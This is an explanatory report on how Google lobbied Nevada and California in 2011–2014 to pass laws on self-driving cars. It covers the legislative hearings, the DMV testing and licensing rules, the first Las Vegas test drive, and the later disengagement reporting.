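# Google X's lobbying for self-driving car laws in Nevada and California

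## Why did Google want a law for self-driving cars?

In 2011 Nevada passed Assembly Bill 511, the first law in the United States to authorize autonomous vehicles, which the state defined as cars that can drive themselves without a person actively controlling them. Google had asked for the law and hired a lobbyist to get it passed. In 2012 Google received the first test license that Nevada issued under the law, and California's governor signed a similar law, Senate Bill 1298, at Google's headquarters.

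Companies seldom ask for new rules on their products, but Google asked Nevada and California to regulate self-driving cars before it had begun to sell them. Critics have since charged that it ended up writing the rules itself. How serious that charge is depends partly on what Google stood to gain, which depends on whether self-driving cars were already legal. Lawyers and reporters disagreed about that at the time.

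Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with a small team of engineers in Google X, its lab for experimental projects. (The lab is now called X, and the car project became the company Waymo in 2016.) Sebastian Thrun, a former Stanford professor, led the team, and Anthony Levandowski focused on hardware. Chris Urmson, a roboticist Google had hired from academia, was another leader and later ran the whole project.

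Levandowski had been working on Google's maps while running a startup, 510 Systems, that was building a self-driving Toyota Prius. Google at first hesitated to back the Prius because of the legal implications of testing it on public roads, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *The Wild West Era of Autonomous Vehicles is Over* (2017), which relies here on reporting by The Guardian. Google's founders agreed to back it after the car made a driverless pizza delivery in San Francisco.

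In October 2010 Google acknowledged that seven of its cars had driven 140,000 miles in California, always with a person inside who could override an error, according to the ABA Journal's *Google Lobbies Nevada for Laws to Allow Self-Driving Cars*. California had no law on such tests, and nobody knew how the state's police would react to them. Levandowski recalled in 2016 that when people asked what was on the cars, "we'd say it's a laser and just drive off."

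### Who regulates a car

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and write the rules of the road. Browne (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, argued that this division breaks down with a fully autonomous car because the car replaces the human driver. Its software is equipment, which the federal government regulates, but it also does the work of a driver, which the states regulate.

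State law includes both statutes and regulations. A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and a state's vehicle code is a body of statutes. A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency writes under a statute and within its limits. In both Nevada and California, that agency is the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A company that wants to influence the rules can therefore lobby both legislators and agency officials.

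In early 2011, neither the federal government nor the states had rules for self-driving cars. NHTSA had not updated its standards for the technology, which left the states room to go first. *Self-Driving Cars Coming Soon to A Street Near You* (Halbur, 2011) quoted the New York Times reporter John Markoff, who said policy makers were warning that the technology might get ahead of existing law, parts of which dated from the era of horse-drawn carriages.

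### Were the cars already legal?

Many people wrote that self-driving cars were illegal. *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014), an Associated Press account of the lobbying, called them "almost certainly illegal in the U.S." Another version of the same story said only that no state had considered whether driverless cars should be legal. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, wrote that the cars "were deemed illegal in all 50 states", but the sentence does not say by whom.

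Ryan Calo, a legal scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, took the opposite view in April 2011, while the Nevada bill was still before the legislature. Calo wrote in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* that a self-driving car should be lawful unless a law prohibits it. On this view, the bill would remove doubt in Nevada rather than lift a ban.

Bryant Walker Smith, a fellow at Stanford, then examined the law in detail in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, a study of about 100 pages that he released as a working paper in 2012 and published in a law review two years later. Smith (2014) started, as Calo had, from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited. He looked for a prohibition in an international treaty, NHTSA's regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states.

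The treaty is the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "able to control" it at all times. The convention has the force of federal law, so no state legislature could override it. Smith thought it probably didn't prohibit Google's test cars, because each carried a person who could start the car, stop it and intervene along the way, and was therefore able to control it. In a shorter piece under the same title, Smith (2013) argued that even a car with nobody behind the wheel would probably comply if it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human would. This bolder reading allows the "driver" to be a computer or a company.

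NHTSA's standards were less of an obstacle. Manufacturers must certify that new vehicles meet them, but Smith found nothing in them that generally prohibits automated driving, with the possible exception of one rule on emergency flashers.

State vehicle codes were a harder legal problem. Legislators had written them assuming that a licensed human would be in the car, exercising judgment, and some provisions may in practice require one. New York tells drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel, though Smith noted that it does not tell them to steer. The District of Columbia requires a driver's "full time and attention". Rules that call for reasonable or prudent driving are far more common. They suit a person who makes decisions in the moment and answers for them afterwards, whereas a self-driving car's designers have made many of the decisions in advance. Smith left open how such rules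 would apply, and to whom. He concluded that the codes probably do not prohibit automated driving but may complicate it, and that many of the complications persist even in states that have passed special laws.

If Smith is right, Nevada's law regulated self-driving cars that were probably already lawful. Smith compared Nevada with Arizona, where a similar bill failed. Nevada required special registration for both the vehicle and its operator, while Arizona required neither. This weakens the idea that Google lobbied for permission the public had withheld, because the law added duties, at least for test cars.

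Smith's legal argument is the stronger one. He searched the legal texts, and the Associated Press cited no statute that forbade what Google was doing. But his study appeared a year or more after Google had decided, and the company's engineers were less confident in 2010. According to a New York Times report from that year, excerpted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*, the Google researchers acknowledged "thorny legal issues" because the law required a human to be in control of a car at all times.

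"Probably legal" is less useful to a company than it sounds. In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who’s at the Wheel?*, Smith called the matter "a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion". A state that supports automated driving may well conclude that its laws already allow it, while a state that resists it will likely conclude that they don't. Google could accept that uncertainty while it had seven prototypes, each with a person ready to take over. But it was a poor basis for selling cars to the public, and a worse one for sending them out empty. Thrun had already invited a conference audience to imagine summoning a Zipcar (a shared rental car) by phone and watching it come around the corner. Smith's argument that automated driving is probably legal is weakest for a car like that, because nobody is inside to intervene.

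### The plan made in Las Vegas

The idea of going to Nevada came out of a conversation at the Consumer Electronics Show, a trade fair in Las Vegas, in January 2011. According to the Associated Press, David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator who had become a lobbyist, got talking with Levandowski about the project's legal hurdles. Goldwater advised against beginning in California, where the political process could be bruising. He suggested that Google start small in neighboring Nevada, whose legislature had a reputation for light regulation. Goldwater worked in Las Vegas and clearly stood to gain from this advice, but it was reasonably sound, and Google hired him.

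He later gave a slightly different reason for the choice, telling the Las Vegas Sun in 2015 that Google came to Nevada after running into regulatory issues in California. That could mean friction with officials there, or only the uncertainty Google faced everywhere; the Associated Press account mentions no order or refusal from a California agency. Smith told the same newspaper that the Nevada law was in some ways a stepping stone to Google testing in California. In December 2013, Levandowski told students at the University of California, Berkeley, that if laws don't exist and you want them, or exist and you dislike them, "you can change them", and so "in Nevada, we did our first bill."

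Google also had reason to seek a law early. The team had concluded that the technology would be ready for the public sooner rather than later, and governments were bound to legislate eventually. The Associated Press explained that if lawmakers acted in response to a bad accident, they could set the technology back years. They were likely to be more favorable if they took up the subject before any such accident, with Google there to explain its cars. The Associated Press quoted nobody at Google for this reasoning, so it may be partly the reporter's reconstruction. But the risk of an accident was real. Former Google executives later described more than a dozen accidents in the project's early years, at least three of them serious, though the company disputed that its cars were unsafe.

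In public, Goldwater argued instead that autonomous cars would be safer than human drivers, save fuel and promote economic development, according to a May 2011 New York Times report quoted on a UMBC web page. These are reasons for a state to welcome the cars, but they don't explain why the cars needed a law.

The same report contained a better clue to Google's aim. The company had hired Goldwater to promote a measure on the licensing and testing of autonomous vehicles, and an exemption that would let people text behind the wheel of one. A test operator, the trained person who must be ready to take control, should not be texting. The exemption makes sense mainly for customers, so Google was already thinking about the people who would one day use the cars. The exemption also addressed the kind of complication Smith would describe a year later, in which a rule for human drivers could still apply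 to the person in the driver's seat even if the car itself was legal.

Smith became the most persistent critic of the strategy's drawbacks. In Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, he argued that specific legal frameworks make the rules more onerous and may not be necessary. He told the Las Vegas Sun that it was not clear that passing a law had led to more testing anywhere. On Robohub, a robotics website, he recalled a 2013 radio program on which another guest had claimed that driverless cars were possible "right here and now". Smith had pointed to the limits of the technology, replying that nobody had designed the research vehicles to drive unsupervised in all conditions, or shown that they could do so at a reasonable level of risk.

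These points weaken the claim that Google needed Nevada's permission to test, as does the fact that the company had driven 140,000 miles in California without a special law. They are less persuasive against the explanation that Google wanted legal certainty for a product still some years off. Smith himself granted that the new laws reduced uncertainty to a limited extent, because "definitely legal" sounds very different from "probably legal". He also thought the laws endorsed the technology's potential, which could help Google win over other states.

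It is harder to establish who at Google approved the plan, because neither the Associated Press's account nor Levandowski's names an executive who did. The Associated Press says only that the company hired Goldwater. Levandowski told The Guardian, in remarks that the Eno Center for Transportation quotes, that he had gone ahead without the people whose job it was: "I thought you could just do it yourself." He then found out that Google had a team and a process for such things, and "got a little bit in trouble for doing it."

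Levandowski's version rests on his own word, given years after the event, and it suits his image as a man who ignored procedure. But he had acted similarly before. When Google's hiring process was too slow for an earlier mapping project, he advertised for drivers on Craigslist and paid them himself. The two accounts could both be true if Levandowski hired Goldwater first and Google then took over the arrangement. Later in 2011, David Estrada, the legal director of Google X, was traveling to Carson City, Nevada's capital, to work on the regulations, so Google had clearly adopted the plan by then.

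Outsiders knew little of this while the bill was taking shape. In April, Calo guessed that Markoff's October 2010 article about Google's cars had prompted the bill, because he had found the article among the exhibits on the state's website. The New York Times reported Goldwater's role in May, with the legislative session due to end in June.

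## How did Nevada's law pass, and what did the first license allow?

On February 22, 2011, five weeks before Assembly Bill 511 was introduced, Goldwater spoke to the Nevada Senate's transportation committee about Senate Bill 140, which would ban texting or holding a phone while driving. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2011), he supported the ban on Google's behalf and then asked the senators to exempt self-driving cars from it.

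He argued that the cars were safer because computers do not take risks and a crying baby cannot distract them. He said Google's test cars had covered 1,000 miles without human intervention and that the engineers had reported only one accident, in which another vehicle rear-ended a Google car at a traffic light. Former Google executives later described many more accidents, though some may have happened after the hearing.

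Goldwater also told the senators that the governor's office and the DMV's director supported allowing the technology in Nevada. He added that Google was working with the Assembly's transportation committee on a bill to create a new class of driver's license. If he was right, Google had gained the support of the agency that would regulate it before the bill had a number.

SB 140 became law with an exemption for self-driving cars. In the text reproduced by Stanford CIS (2011), a person is "deemed not to be operating a motor vehicle" if artificial-intelligence software is driving the car and the law authorizes the car to drive that way. AB 511 was the only Nevada law authorizing self-driving cars, so the exemption depended on it.

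### Two ideas in one bill

The Assembly's transportation committee introduced AB 511 on March 28 and held a hearing on it on April 7. The committee's chair, Marilyn Dondero Loop, explained that the bill combined two separate requests, one on electric cars and one on autonomous vehicles. Mike Draper, a lobbyist for General Motors, presented the electric car half, which was meant to encourage people to buy electric cars through a parking program. He thought the two requests were combined because both had initially involved work for the DMV, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011).

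Goldwater, who had testified on a different bill for two taxi companies earlier that afternoon, then presented the other half. He asked the committee to imagine calling a car by phone. It would arrive empty, take its passenger to work and leave to collect somebody else. Trucks would see in every direction, and cars would drop people at the door and then park themselves. He stressed economic development as well as safety and fuel savings, saying Nevada could attract manufacturing and engineering work by passing a law before the technology arrived. Google wanted no grants or special tax breaks, he said, only "the right to ask the DMV for the endorsement."

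An endorsement is an addition to an ordinary driver's license that lets the holder drive a particular kind of vehicle. The bill originally called for a separate class of license, but Troy Dillard, the DMV's deputy director, had just proposed an endorsement instead after discussing the bill's cost with Goldwater. With a later starting date and a change to the electric-car half of the bill, the department could do the work without extra money.

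Assemblyman Randy Kirner asked whether there was a commitment "by General Motors or whomever" to develop the technology in Nevada, or whether the work would also go to California, Arizona, Utah and Michigan. Goldwater offered no commitment. He replied that in a global economy "it is hard to commit to be somewhere or do something," but that states with forward-looking laws were more likely to attract business.

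Other members were more playful. Scott Hammond wondered about sending his children to their grandmother's house alone, and Goldwater assured him that the children would one day be safer in a self-driving car than with him driving. John Hambrick asked when the cars would arrive and suggested five years. Goldwater called the timing an argument between billionaires and engineers.

Dondero Loop asked whether anyone opposed the bill, and nobody did. The lack of opposition is weak evidence that legislators had examined the idea closely. Only four people testified on AB 511 that day, and only Goldwater described how the cars worked. The one supporter who didn't represent the DMV or either of the two companies was a lobbyist for the City of Reno, who spoke about the environment and solar-powered parking kiosks.

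The committee approved the bill a week later. Its policy analyst described it as "kind of two separate ideas put into the same bill," according to the Nevada Legislature's minutes for April 14.

Senator Ben Kieckhefer asked the hardest question about the technology in the Senate's finance committee on June 4. He pointed out that some cars on sale could already park themselves, and asked whether their owners would need special certification too. Goldwater said no, because a self-parking car used sensors but did not meet the rest of the bill's definition. Kieckhefer read the definition back to him and did not seem satisfied. Goldwater also said that the DMV would work out a definition, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Finance* (2011). Supporters from a natural gas company, a conservation group and the City of Reno spoke next, mainly about cleaner fuels.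 The committee approved the bill unanimously.

The Assembly passed AB 511 by 36 votes to 6 on May 30, and the Senate passed it by 20 to 1 on June 6. The Senate made a late amendment, which the Assembly accepted the same day, according to the official history in the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011). Because the bill combined self-driving cars with free parking, the votes do not show which of the two the seven opponents objected to, or how many supporters would have voted for self-driving cars alone. Governor Brian Sandoval signed the bill on June 16, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

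### What the law required

Early reports in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011) and Popular Science's *Nevada Is the First State to Pass Driverless Car Legislation* (2011) wrongly said that Nevada's Department of Transportation would write the rules. The bill as introduced did give that department the task, as Calo had noted in April, which explains the mistake. At the April 7 hearing, Assemblyman Jason Frierson asked why the Department of Transportation, and not the DMV, would set the insurance requirements. Goldwater thought it was a drafting issue. The enrolled bill, the final version that went to the governor, assigns the rules to the DMV (*Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, Nevada Legislature).

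The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that "uses artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a human operator's active intervention. The extract in *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law* (Blackman, 2012) also defines sensors as including cameras, lasers and radar, and artificial intelligence as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings." The definition of artificial intelligence is loose enough to cover much ordinary software. The law therefore relied mainly on the words "drive itself" to distinguish Google's Prius from other cars, and Kieckhefer had already shown that those words were open to argument.

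The law also ordered the DMV to write regulations authorizing autonomous vehicles on Nevada's highways and to create the license endorsement. The regulations had to cover several subjects, which the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2013) lists:

- what a vehicle must have before it may operate on a highway
- insurance for testing and operation
- minimum safety standards
- testing, and its restriction to specified geographic areas
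- anything else the DMV considered necessary

The legislature set no safety standard of its own. It left the DMV to decide how much experience a company needed, how many people had to be in a test car and how much insurance was enough.

### The DMV's rules

The rules took effect on March 1, 2012, the same day as the law's sections on autonomous vehicles. The Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) answered Kieckhefer's question in its opening pages. Parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and similar systems do not make a car autonomous. To qualify, a car must be able to carry out all the mechanical operations of driving without a person's active control or continuous monitoring.

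The rules distinguished testing, when a developer runs the cars to develop or check the technology, from deployment, when the public uses them. A company needed a one-year license to test. To get it, the company had to prove that its cars had already driven at least 10,000 miles in total in autonomous mode, in varied weather, on different types of road and at different times of day. It also had to demonstrate the technology to the DMV, propose test locations and show that its cars could handle the conditions there.

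The DMV expected companies to drive the 10,000 miles in another state or at a test facility. This was a sensible precaution for Nevada, but it suited Google, which had driven far more than that in California before AB 511 existed. A new company would have to drive those miles elsewhere before it could start in Nevada, even though the state was advertising itself as open to the technology.

Nevada relied heavily on the company's own assurances about safety, requiring it to affirm, to the best of its knowledge, that each car was safe to operate on the highway. Each car also needed a switch within easy reach for turning the system on and off, and a way to alert the operator if the technology failed. A separate recorder had to store the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision, and the data had to be kept for three years. The police and insurance companies had asked for the recorder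 to help them establish whether the car was driving itself when it crashed.

The DMV said it lacked the expertise to write technical safety standards like those of the federal government and the car manufacturers. Instead, it planned to have each company demonstrate its cars, and to use the demonstrations to decide where the company could test.

A test car on the road had to carry two people unless the DMV had approved another arrangement in advance. Both needed a driver's license and training in the car's abilities and limits, and both had to watch for faults. One, the test operator, had to sit where he or she could take complete control of the steering, throttle and brakes. The company could test only in the locations listed on a certificate, which it had to keep in the car.

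The company had to report any accident involving a test car, or any traffic citation its operator received, within 10 business days. The rules did not require reports of disengagements, which are switches from self-driving to human control during a test because the system failed or the operator stepped in. The DMV therefore would not routinely learn of crashes that an alert operator had prevented.

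The cost depended partly on the number of cars. A company had to deposit cash or provide a surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay up to a set sum if the company fails to meet its obligations. The bond was $1 million for up to five cars, $2 million for six to ten and $3 million for any larger number. A company with eight cars would thus need:

| Requirement | Calculation | Amount |
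|---|---|---|
| Surety bond or cash deposit | 6–10 cars | $2,000,000 |
| Application fee | one application | $100 |
| Test license plates | 8 × $12 | $96 |

The two fees total $196, and an older statute adds another charge. A company that bought a bond would pay the issuer a fraction of the $2 million. These sums were trivial for Google, and even a small company might have found it harder to complete the 10,000 miles than to raise the money.

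The rules also covered cars sold to the public, although nobody was selling one yet. Before a dealer could offer one for sale, the manufacturer or a licensed private facility had to certify that it met the DMV's requirements, including the ability to obey Nevada's traffic laws. The customer would need the new endorsement, which cost $5 and was marked "G" on the license. If the certificate stated that the car could operate with nobody inside, its owner could send it out empty, as Goldwater had asked the Assembly committee to imagine.

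Whoever engaged the autonomous system counted as the driver under the traffic laws, even if that person was not in the car. This partly answered Smith's question about who must obey rules written for human drivers. It also fit oddly with SB 140, which did not treat a customer reading a text message in a self-driving car as operating it for the purposes of the phone ban. The same customer was still the driver if the car ran a red light.

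### The test drive in Las Vegas

Google demonstrated its car to the DMV on May 1, 2012. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum later obtained the driving log and related emails under freedom of information law, and Harris described them in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. Urmson sat in the driver's seat of a Toyota Prius, with Levandowski beside him. The two examiners sat in the back. They were Bruce Breslow, the DMV's director, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing.

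The drive covered 22 kilometers (about 14 miles) around Las Vegas. Google had mapped the area and chosen the route, which the DMV had agreed to. For each traffic situation, the examiners marked whether the car drove itself, needed some help from Urmson or gave him full control.

The Prius did well in ordinary traffic. It handled four-way stops, stopped for pedestrians and merged smoothly onto a freeway. When a bicycle weaved in front of it, the car dropped back and then passed safely. Breslow called it "extra cautious" at crosswalks and "perhaps overly cautious" when approaching some traffic lights.

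The car had more trouble with roadwork. At a partly blocked road, it switched back and forth between autonomous and manual modes, then braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take control. Wojcik also noted that the car needed help with some turns but did not say why. Google's engineers had to take over twice in all, by Harris's count, but the examiners passed the car.

They did so without seeing the car in several situations that Google had ruled out or the route had avoided. Google told the DMV before the test that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, and that its policy was to have humans drive at railroad crossings without signals. Google also described roundabouts as particularly challenging, and the route had none. Breslow defended this approach in an email to colleagues, arguing that the DMV could not fail an applicant for being unable to handle a traffic circle if the applicant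 had said that the car couldn't yet do it.

Breslow's reasoning seems consistent with the rules. Nevada was licensing a test program in places the DMV had approved, with a trained operator ready to take over, so two takeovers did not disqualify the car. It is more troubling that Google chose the route. The rules let an applicant propose where it would test, but an examiner who wants to find a car's weaknesses should not let the applicant choose the route. The drive showed that the Prius could handle much of Las Vegas in good weather, on streets Google had already mapped, but it did not independently measure how safe the car was.

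After the car took another test in Carson City, a DMV committee approved the license. On May 4 Google received red license plates with gold lettering, numbered AU-001. The license allowed Google to test on public roads in approved locations for a year, with two people in the car. It did not allow Google to sell cars or offer driverless rides.

Google made little use of the Nevada license. The company did most of its testing in California, and after the license expired in May 2013, Google did not renew it for at least eight months. This was disappointing given Kirner's question about a commitment to Nevada. Goldwater nevertheless told the Las Vegas Sun in 2015 that the law had had "tremendous economic impact" because it brought Nevada to the attention of many technology companies. That may be true of other companies, but getting the state's first license did not lead Google to do most of its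 work there.

### Nevada's system today

Nevada has since replaced much of this system. In 2017 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 69, which reduced the DMV's authority. A speaker at a Senate hearing that June linked the change to the progress of the technology and said it would remove some safety standards (Nevada Legislature, 2017). The DMV repealed at least two of its 2012 rules in March 2019, according to the histories attached to *Section 482A.130* and *Section 482A.150* of the Nevada Administrative Code.

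Nevada's current law, *Chapter 482A*, relies largely on companies to certify their own vehicles. The DMV may require a certificate that a vehicle meets the law's requirements, but the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system can provide it. According to the Nevada DMV, the company sends a packet of documents, which the department reviews before issuing a certificate of compliance for the make, model and year. The law does not require 10,000 miles of prior driving or a state driving test, and it bars the DMV from adding its own requirements.

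A fully autonomous vehicle does not need anyone inside, even during testing. It must be able to obey traffic laws and to reach a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, if its driving system fails. The law now treats the driving system as performing any physical act that a human driver would otherwise have to perform. In 2012, the DMV had looked for a person to treat as the driver, even if that person was not in the car.

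The financial requirement has moved the other way. Before testing, a company must show $5 million in insurance or provide a bond or deposit of that size, regardless of how many cars it has. It must still report a test crash within 10 business days, but only if somebody is hurt or the damage probably exceeds $750. AB 69 also introduced permits for companies that offer commercial rides in autonomous vehicles (Nevada Legislature, *Nevada 2017 AB69 Enrolled*, 2017).

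Some legislators have tried to bring back a human operator for heavy vehicles. Senate Bill 395 would have required a person with a commercial driver's license aboard certain autonomous trucks, according to a machine-written summary in Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill requiring CDL-trained human operator on heavy autonomous vehicles* (2025). Plural Policy's *SB 395* (2025) records that the bill passed the Senate in April 2025 but died in the Assembly in May.

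## What did California's law and testing rules require?

Google was lobbying in California months before its car took the driving test in Las Vegas. From October 2011 to July 2012 it repeatedly approached the state's legislature, DMV and highway patrol about self-driving cars. Elinson's *Google Car Zooms Toward Legal Status* reports that Google paid $140,000 in that period for the services of Sacramento lobbyist Jonathan Ross.

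In January 2012 the company met Alex Padilla, a Democratic state senator with an engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who agreed to sponsor a bill. He introduced Senate Bill 1298 on February 23. In March he rode to the state Capitol in the driver's seat of a Google car, with Levandowski beside him. He then announced the bill at a news conference with Google officials, according to the press release in KQED's *Google Driverless Car Arrives in Capitol*.

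Nevada's AB 511 helped Padilla persuade his colleagues to act, the Associated Press reported, because nobody in California's government wanted a flagship company to move jobs out of the state. That risk was probably smaller than it looked, since Google would make little use of its Nevada license, but legislators could not have known this. Google had also given some of them rides in its Prius, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan for self-driving cars passes California Senate hurdle*.

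The California bill had seven supporters and no opponents in April, according to Cornwell's *Bill Analysis* (2012), a report for the Senate's transportation committee. Besides Google and a technology trade association, the supporters were two fence contractors' groups, a builders' association, an engineering contractors' association and the Flasher Barricade Association. By late June, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012) also listed insurers, makers of vehicle parts and a foundation for disabled people's independent living centers as supporters, along with three opponents. Two of the opponents represented carmakers, who feared lawsuits over Google equipment added to their cars, and the third was Consumer Alert.

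Few legislators voted against the bill. The Senate passed it by 37 to 0 on May 21, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 74 to 2 on August 28. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 33 to 0, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012) also lists an Assembly vote of 51 to 25, which was on amendments four days before the final vote.

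Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on September 25 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, after riding there in a self-driving Prius. He said that anyone who found the car driving itself would be "a little skittish" at first but would get over it. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected autonomous vehicles to be on sale within a decade. Brin also said that Google planned to work with the car industry and had no plans to make its own cars.

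### What the statute said

The version of SB 1298 that reached its first committee in April went further than the final law. It explicitly permitted a car to drive with nobody inside if the manufacturer certified that the technology met six requirements. The bill did not specify who would receive the certificate.

According to Cornwell's summary, the bill's supporters told the committee they wanted explicit permission because companies investing in the technology needed to be confident that the end product would be legal to drive in California. This is good evidence that Google was seeking legal certainty for a future product.

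Cornwell also raised the practical questions of who would report the accident or exchange insurance details if an empty car crashed, and how the police could cite a driver who was not there. The person who had switched the car on might be far away, even in another state.

The April bill would also have favored Google over new competitors. Like Nevada's rules, it required a company to drive 10,000 miles in autonomous mode before it could test. Once the bill became law, a new company would have had no legal way to drive those miles in California, while Google had already driven them many times over. The requirement was gone by June, so the final law did not give Google this advantage.

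The law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2012), added section 38750 to California's Vehicle Code. In it, the legislature declared that the state "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate" autonomous vehicles, which agrees with Smith's view that the cars were probably legal already. The legislature also declared that developers had operated them safely on the state's roads, though it had little evidence beyond the developers' own claims. Google said its cars had driven 300,000 miles in self-driving mode without an accident, but no state rule required it to report crashes during tests.

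A company testing an autonomous vehicle could let only its employees, contractors or other people it designated operate the car. The operator had to hold the right license and sit in the driver's seat, watching the car and able to take immediate manual control. The company also needed $5 million in insurance, a surety bond for that amount, or proof that it could pay that amount itself.

Any other use required the DMV's approval. The manufacturer had to certify, among other things, that the car had an accessible on-off mechanism and a way to warn the operator if the technology failed. If the operator did not respond, the car had to be able to stop. It also needed a crash recorder that met the same requirements as Nevada's. Buyers had to receive a written description of the information the technology collected.

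The statute gave the DMV until January 1, 2015 to write detailed rules, including any standards the department thought necessary for safe operation "with or without the presence of a driver inside the vehicle." California law therefore left open the possibility of empty cars from the start, although the Assembly Committee on Transportation had advised legislators to remove that option until the technology was proven.

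The legislature added several safeguards for such cars. The DMV had to hold public hearings on any rules for them and notify the legislature when a company applied for approval. It could impose extra requirements, including a driver in the seat, and no approval could take effect until 180 days after the application. But if a company satisfied the DMV that its cars were safe and complied with the rules, the DMV had to approve them.

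The April bill required cars to let a person take over through the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, but only if the technology needed a driver in the vehicle. The final law dropped that condition. Read literally, it allowed a car to drive with nobody inside but still required controls for a human operator, which did not suit the car Google later built.

### The testing rules of 2014

SB 1298 left existing testing rights unchanged until 120 days after the DMV adopted its regulations. Google could therefore keep testing without a permit for almost two years after the bill was signed.

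The DMV wrote the testing rules first. It took public comments until January 13, 2014 and held a hearing the next day, according to The IT Law Wiki. The rules took effect on September 16. That day the DMV issued permits for 29 cars, 25 for Google and two each for Mercedes and Volkswagen, the Associated Press (2014) reported. Until then, the DMV had not known how many self-driving cars were on the state's roads.

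California's testing rules, reprinted in full in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), set strict requirements for the test operator, whom California calls a test driver. Test drivers had to have held a license for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that had injured or killed anyone. They also could not have a drunk-driving conviction from the previous ten years. The company had to train them in the technology's limits and in recovering from hazardous situations, and send the DMV a course outline. During a test, the driver was responsible for obeying traffic laws even while the car was driving itself.

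California required less proof than Nevada that the car was ready. The company first had to test the car under controlled conditions that resembled the roads it would use, and then conclude for itself that the car was reasonably safe. California's DMV did not require a demonstration like the one Breslow and Wojcik had watched from the back seat in Las Vegas.

| Requirement for testing | Nevada, 2012 | California, 2014 |
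|---|---|---|
| Earlier autonomous driving | 10,000 miles | No set distance |
| Demonstration to the DMV | Yes | No |
| People in the car | Normally two | One, in the driver's seat |
| Test locations | Listed on a certificate | No list |
| Financial cover | $1–3 million, by fleet size | $5 million |
| Crash reports | Within 10 business days | Within 10 days |
| Disengagement reports | None | Every year |

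The fees were again very low. A permit cost $150 for up to 10 cars and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each further group of that size, so Google could license its 25 cars and up to 60 drivers for $250. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit if a company's testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public. A company could not sell a used test car to an ordinary buyer, but it could transfer the car to another permit holder, a museum, or a research or educational institution, or have it dismantled.

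Google's newest plan conflicted with these rules. In May 2014 the company said it wanted to give Californians access to a small fleet of prototypes that it would build without a steering wheel or pedals. The testing rules don't separately require a steering wheel, but they do require a test driver who can take immediate physical control from the driver's seat, which is impossible in a car without controls. Google therefore had to fit controls before testing the prototype on public roads, or wait for the rules on public use, which the Associated Press then expected to allow driverless cars by June 2015.

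### Counting disengagements

California's main addition to Nevada's requirements was the annual report on disengagements. A company had to report each time the technology failed or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. It had to give the type of road and the cause, such as weather, construction or an emergency, along with the miles each car drove in autonomous mode. If the car had warned the driver of a failure, the company also had to report how long the driver took to take control.

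The DMV released the first reports in January 2016, covering seven companies from fall 2014 through November 2015. Google reported 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars aren't ready yet* (2016). That implies about 424,000 miles of autonomous driving. Technology failures caused 272 of these disengagements, and test drivers chose to take over in the other 69. Automotive Fleet reported that the average distance between disengagements of one type rose from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later.

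The public could now see how often a person had to take over from the car, which Nevada's rules had let the company keep to itself. The figures are less useful for comparing companies, because each company judged when safety had required a takeover, and a car on a quiet freeway faces fewer difficulties than one in San Francisco. A cautious test driver could also make a car look worse by taking over early. Google's improvement over the year is therefore more informative than its rank among the seven companies, though that comparison also depends on whether Google drove on similar roads throughout.

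### From a required driver to an empty seat

The DMV missed its January 1, 2015 deadline for the rules on public use, and on December 16, 2015 it released only a draft. The draft was not what Google had hoped for. According to an article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, a group that campaigned for strict rules, every autonomous car would need a steering wheel and pedals, and a licensed driver with a special operator's certificate would have to sit behind them, ready to take control. The department said it would deal with fully autonomous vehicles in "subsequent regulatory packages," according to Automotive Fleet.

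Google objected to the draft because the company planned to build a car that needed no driver. Ramsey (2016) wrote that the draft "essentially would undermine the company's efforts." Google could also test elsewhere, and had started doing so in Austin, Texas, the previous summer.

The statute gave each side some support. The clause about the brake, accelerator and steering wheel supported the DMV. Its case for requiring a licensed driver in every car was weaker, because the legislature had told it to write standards for cars with or without a driver inside, and had allowed it to insist on a driver after reviewing a particular application. A general ban on cars without a driver, even a temporary one, postponed part of that work. The DMV's caution was still understandable, because the evidence it was about to publish showed that Google's test drivers had to take over hundreds of times a year.

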